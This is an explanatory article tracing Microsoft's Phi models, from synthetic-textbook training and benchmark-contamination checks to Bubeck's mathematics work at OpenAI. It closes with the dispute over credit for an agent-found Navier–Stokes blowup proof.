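Microsoft called its safety training for Phi-3 a "break-fix" cycle. Developers fine-tuned the model on examples of safe answers, and a team of testers then tried to provoke harmful ones. The developers wrote new training examples to correct the failures and repeated the process several times. The cycle can fix only the kinds of failure that the testers think to look for.

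Phi-4 (December 2024) had 14 billion parameters. Synthetic text made up 40% of its training mixture, and the rest was web pages, rewritten web pages, code, books and academic papers. Microsoft reported that Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that had generated much of the synthetic text, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The developers found that models trained on synthetic text alone did worse on tests of factual knowledge.

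With each release the models also became more expensive to train:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen | Operations (6 × N × D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁰ |
| phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |

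Phi-3-mini took nearly as much computation to train as StarCoder, and Phi-4 took about 2,000 times as much as phi-1. The later models were still small, so they took little computation to run, but they no longer supported the original claim that good data could replace most of the training.

In April 2025 Microsoft turned Phi-4 into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The developers fine-tuned it on more than a million problems with solutions generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. For a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, they added a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to about 6,000 mathematics problems. Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, released in March 2026, accepts images as well as text and can answer with or without long reasoning, depending on the question.

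### Did the models train for the tests?

Anyone who generates training text for a model can unintentionally include practice for the benchmarks. Searching for copied text is not enough to rule this out, because an exercise can prepare a model for a test problem without sharing a sentence with it. Outsiders could not examine phi-1's exercises because Microsoft released the model but withheld details of how it generated the data.

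Gunasekar and colleagues investigated the problem themselves. They first looked for shared runs of 13 words and found four HumanEval problems that had one in common with an exercise, all by coincidence. Then they compared the meaning and structure of the code, removed the exercises that resembled HumanEval problems, and retrained phi-1. In the most aggressive version they removed 354,000 exercises, about 40% of the total:

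| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder, with a better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 with a similar exercise | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 48 without one | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

The Phi team concluded that contamination did not explain phi-1's success, because the model still beat StarCoder "by a large margin" after being retrained without the exercises that resembled test problems. The margin was six problems out of 164. On the 48 problems that resembled no exercise, StarCoder solved 15 and the retrained phi-1 solved 13, but 48 problems are too few to show which model is better. When the team used stricter definitions of similarity, and so removed fewer exercises, the retrained phi-1 was three or four percentage points ahead on the problems without a match.

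Colleagues who had not seen the exercises also wrote 50 deliberately unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. phi-1's lead was one point, compared with 17 on HumanEval, though the team described its score as significantly higher. Both checks suggest that phi-1 was about level with StarCoder on unfamiliar problems and ahead on problems like those in its training data. Matching a model twelve times its size was still a considerable achievement, though the headline scores made it look larger.

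Outside researchers tested later Phi models on arithmetic. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of the GSM8K test and without help from any language model. They matched the new problems to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. People working under a time limit also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old. A model that does worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K has therefore probably adapted to the original test in some way.

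| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points | Gap with another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini (128k) | 75.7% | 74.6% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium (4k) | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |

(The labels 4k and 128k refer to how many thousand tokens a version can take in at once.)

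Every Phi model did worse on the new problems under the standard prompt, and Zhang and colleagues found this pattern most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families. GPT-4 did slightly better on the new set. The size of each gap is less certain, because several changed considerably when the researchers used worked examples from outside GSM8K in the prompt. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters also had gaps of 5 to 6 points under the standard prompt, so the problem was not limited to models trained on textbook-like data.

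The gaps are also small compared with the scores. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, almost as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters. Li and colleagues' web-only model had scored under 3% on GSM8K, while phi-1.5 solved 27% of the new problems, which it could not have seen. Most of the arithmetic ability that phi-1.5 gained from synthetic data therefore carried over to unfamiliar problems.

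Copied test questions are only one possible cause of the gaps. Across all the models, those that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers might also collect training data similar to a benchmark, or choose the final version of a model by its benchmark score. Either practice would raise the score even if no test questions had leaked into the training data. Collecting similar data is a particular risk when developers design the training text themselves.

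Phi-4's developers at Microsoft said they had improved their removal of test questions from the training data. They also tested the model on the November 2024 American Mathematics Competitions, held after they had finished collecting that data, and it outscored GPT-4o. The timing rules out leaked questions as an explanation, but not training aimed at competition mathematics in general. The test also covers only one of the subjects in which Microsoft claimed an advantage.

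### Synthetic textbooks outside Microsoft

When OpenAI released the open-weights gpt-oss models in August 2025, the software engineer Sean Goedecke suggested that they were in effect the next Phi models. He noted that they did well on benchmarks but had relatively little general knowledge, that Bubeck had by then joined OpenAI, and that synthetic text gives a company more control over what an openly released model learns. This is conjecture, since OpenAI described the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge.

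Published experiments support the method, but with more qualifications than the title "Textbooks Are All You Need" suggests. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic textbooks were notably worse at predicting many kinds of ordinary text. But mixing about one part rephrased web pages with two parts natural web text could make training several times faster.

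In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Chinese universities tested what makes a synthetic textbook useful. They generated 686,000 books on more than 15,000 subjects. For each book, a language model planned a table of contents and then wrote the sections from retrieved source documents. In mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the ordinary books, which made up 8% of the text, with the synthetic ones. The average score over 28 benchmarks rose by 1.09 points.

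Nearly all of that gain disappeared when the researchers trained on the same text but treated each section as a separate document. All of it disappeared when they had a model rephrase the source documents one by one instead of planning a book. In this experiment, then, synthetic prose was little or no better than ordinary books unless it was arranged into a coherent book. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so part of a one-point difference could be chance, but the complete books also did better when the researchers repeated the main comparisons on Llama 3.

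## Bubeck's move to OpenAI and its mathematics programme

Microsoft announced on October 14, 2024 that Bubeck, by then a vice-president in charge of its small language models, was leaving for OpenAI. According to Srinivasaragavan (2024), in *Microsoft VP of AI research leaves to join OpenAI*, the company said he wanted to further his work "toward developing AGI". It added that most of his Phi colleagues were staying to keep developing the models.

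Microsoft both funded and competed with OpenAI, Bubeck's new employer. Bass (2024), in *Microsoft artificial intelligence VP Bubeck to join OpenAI*, described Microsoft as OpenAI's largest investor and gave OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Bubeck had applied a much lower standard to GPT-4, one that a system could meet without being able to take over many people's jobs.

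At OpenAI, Bubeck became known for his claims about AI in mathematics. Success in mathematics seems easier to define than general intelligence because a proof is either valid or not, but it was harder to settle whether a proof was new and who deserved credit for it.

### Rediscoveries and the Erdős problems

On August 20, 2025, Bubeck tested GPT-5 on his old field, convex optimization. He chose a paper on gradient descent that was too recent to be in the model's training data. Each step of gradient descent lowers the value of the function, and the paper's new question was whether each step lowers it by no more than the one before.

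The answer depends on the step size. Let L be the fastest rate at which the function's slope can change. The first version of the paper proved that the gains never increase if the step size is at most 1/L, and gave counterexamples above 1.75/L. GPT-5 extended the proof to 1.5/L, but the paper's human authors had already published a second version that extended it to 1.75/L. Bubeck later presented the experiment as a rediscovery.

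In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven others. According to TechCrunch (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he knew of no papers that solved them, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post. Bubeck, who had also been promoting GPT-5's achievements, acknowledged that "only solutions in the literature were found" but suggested that this was still an accomplishment.

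The search did help Bloom, who had not known about the papers. But this time the model had found its answers on the internet, which was what Bubeck had worried about with GPT-4 in 2023.

OpenAI was more careful in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies it released with university and national laboratory researchers in November 2025. A separate chapter covered rediscoveries, starting with Bubeck's optimization experiment. OpenAI reported elsewhere in the collection that GPT-5 helped with literature searches and difficult computations, and produced new proofs. Case studies like these show that a model can help an expert, but they don't measure how often it does.

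By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing solutions to previously unsolved problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included solutions to two Erdős problems about networks. A model called Astra generated the arguments, and OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and check the proofs in Lean. OpenAI argued that naming a human as the author of such a proof would misrepresent how it was produced.

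Three mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had treated earlier research, according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a collection of posts and statements. One of them, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, said a result on sphere packing relied on his 2016 paper. OpenAI promised updates in line with normal academic practice. Five weeks later, the company faced a similar complaint about a much more famous problem.

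### The Navier–Stokes problem

By September 2026 Bubeck was head of mathematics research at OpenAI, according to Loupia's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* (2026). On September 8 the company announced that its agents had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem.

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and forecasters use to calculate how air and water move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

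∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, and the left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side gives the effects of pressure p, viscosity ν (internal friction, which evens out differences in speed) and any external force f. The second equation means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

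Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup. The official problem offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them is enough:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | External force | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite space | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
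| B | A box that repeats in all directions | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | Infinite space | Smooth | Some flow breaks down |
| D | A box that repeats in all directions | Smooth | Some flow breaks down |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents proved C and D. In their solution, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without bound in a finite time although its energy stays finite. The proof does not refute A or B, which allow no external force, so it leaves open whether a fluid's speed can grow without bound in the absence of one. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast. At small enough scales it consists of separate molecules, and the equations no longer describe it.

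The difficulty lies in keeping the force smooth. Take any incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite, and solve the first equation for f:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − νΔu.

With this force, the flow satisfies the equations. But the force normally becomes infinite too, so the example proves nothing interesting. For the force f to stay smooth, the terms on the right must grow enormously and still cancel very precisely. The agents achieved this with a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, spinning faster as it shrinks.

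Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the strategy. Since 2013 most researchers on these problems had looked for blowups with computer simulations and then proved that the simulations' errors were too small to matter. Martínez-Zoroa began working without computers in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. The two build a flow from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and the combined flow blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but adding the layers made the force rough.

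Both OpenAI and a rival pair of mathematicians relied heavily on this method, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. eChai Ventures pointed out that OpenAI's announcement on X mentioned neither of them.

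### How the agents found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones. They ran it as many agents at once, each able to run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The agents worked in groups and could message others in their group. Some groups received statements A and B, and others C and D.

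The researchers also gave the agents easier problems. About 100 agents spent some 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blowup with no external force. This persuaded the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

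A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The Navier–Stokes agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, more than twice as many as phi-1 processed in pretraining. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

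A Lean check almost guarantees that a proof is correct, as Scientific American noted. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the prize problem.

Bubeck said in a private message that the proof had needed "very little human input". OpenAI's account supports this for the mathematics but not for the project as a whole. Its researchers chose the problems, decided which groups should get more agents, and passed ideas between the groups. Bubeck said nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could hardly have supplied the argument themselves.

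### The dispute over credit

The rumours had grown out of work by Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They had spent a year extending the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa method with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster described the collaboration as purely personal, with no official involvement by either employer.

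On September 3, as the rumours spread, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to explain this. The mathematician offered him computing power and asked for details so that they could avoid competing. OpenAI had already been running its agents for two days.

After OpenAI had checked its proof, Bubeck messaged Alpöge to propose a joint announcement. He believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, and wrote, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan". He and a colleague then spoke to Buckmaster twice on Sunday, September 6. Alpöge was not on the calls. Buckmaster published his account late the following night, alongside the pair's papers. Bubeck first called the allegations "false and inflammatory", then gave his version on X on September 8. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* quotes it at length.

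| Point | Buckmaster's account | Bubeck's account |
|---|---|---|
| The offers | OpenAI made two. The pair could publish their Euler result a day before OpenAI published its proof, or Buckmaster alone could write up the Navier–Stokes result and credit OpenAI's model. | The two sides discussed several options, including one in which Buckmaster would be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof. |
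| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck said twice that he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. | He "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He said it "would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee", because he thought it inappropriate for one to be an author of OpenAI's work. |
| Buckmaster's career | When Buckmaster said he would go public, he heard in reply, "Why would you ruin your career?" He took this as a threat. | Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. Bubeck asked why anyone would risk their career over them, and withdrew the remark at once. |

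Bubeck wrote that he deeply apologised for his "extremely poor choice of words" about Buckmaster's career. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Bubeck and the rest of the team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout".

Buckmaster and Bubeck could both be telling the truth about what Bubeck asked for in the authorship dispute. Buckmaster made his complaint while describing the offer to write up the Navier–Stokes proof, and Bubeck's denial covers only Alpöge's own work, such as the Euler proof. Alpöge, who wrote that he had heard the loud conversation in the hallway, also understood the condition to apply to the prize-winning result.

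They disagree about whether excluding Alpöge was fair. Neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge had written OpenAI's proof, so the only difference between them as possible authors was Alpöge's employer. Bubeck said that the pair had used internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof, and that he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster declined both offers.

OpenAI credits the pair with priority on the forced Euler problem and claims priority on Navier–Stokes for itself. It has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

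### Whether the pair's drafts helped OpenAI

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. When Buckmaster asked on the calls whether OpenAI's model had access to the drafts, he was told that it did not look up user data. He then asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them, and said he got no answer. His statement did not accuse OpenAI of using the drafts, because he did not know whether it had.

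OpenAI has said publicly that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely that the pair's usage improved its models, but "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" did so. Buckmaster responded that the new model's training had begun on August 28, after he and Alpöge had their Euler proof. Their drafts could therefore have been in the training data, but the timing is not evidence that they were.

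The proofs do not settle the matter either. OpenAI points out that its Euler result needs no external force, while the pair's does. At a press briefing, Bubeck denied using their work but acknowledged that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method, according to eChai Ventures. Buckmaster found the choice of method suspicious because almost nobody else was pursuing it and he did not think a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. But the agents could also read stored web pages, and the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa was already public.

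After he began reading OpenAI's proof, Alpöge thought it looked closer to another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had not published. If a detailed comparison confirmed this, the public literature would explain OpenAI's proof less completely. TNW listed other evidence that could help, including the agents' logs and whether the pair's Codex accounts allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

The uncertainty affects more people than the two mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. A company that sells these tools and also competes with its customers to solve the same problems has a conflict of interest, even if no employee reads a customer's files.

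### A new way of publishing results

Five days before the announcement, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who has worked on Navier–Stokes, warned that a company might solve the problem with enormous computing power while keeping the process private. The problem would then stop inspiring new ideas, he said, and mathematics would gain little in return. Buckmaster apologised for the pair's rushed Euler paper, which he called "AI slop", and said they had wanted to spend weeks making it readable.

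On September 21 OpenAI announced that it would work with an independent advisory group, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, on how to review and communicate such results. By then OpenAI's model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

The first large release under the new arrangement came on October 6. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that it contained 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. If each group corresponds to roughly one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. Bubeck's group gave no comparable count for its GPT-4 experiments in 2023.

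OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* described the other changes. The company put the papers in a public repository with procedures for correcting them and adding citations. It included Lean versions of many of the proofs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It estimated that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of work by the Pro version of ChatGPT. That is far less than the Navier–Stokes effort used, which suggests that most of these problems did not need thousands of agents.

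On October 26, OpenAI released three major results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups of researchers to understand the manuscripts. The experts recommended a different release strategy for each result.

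These measures make it easier to check the proofs and add missing citations. But outsiders could not repeat the work when OpenAI published the October 6 papers, because the model was still private. OpenAI said then that it was working to release the model.
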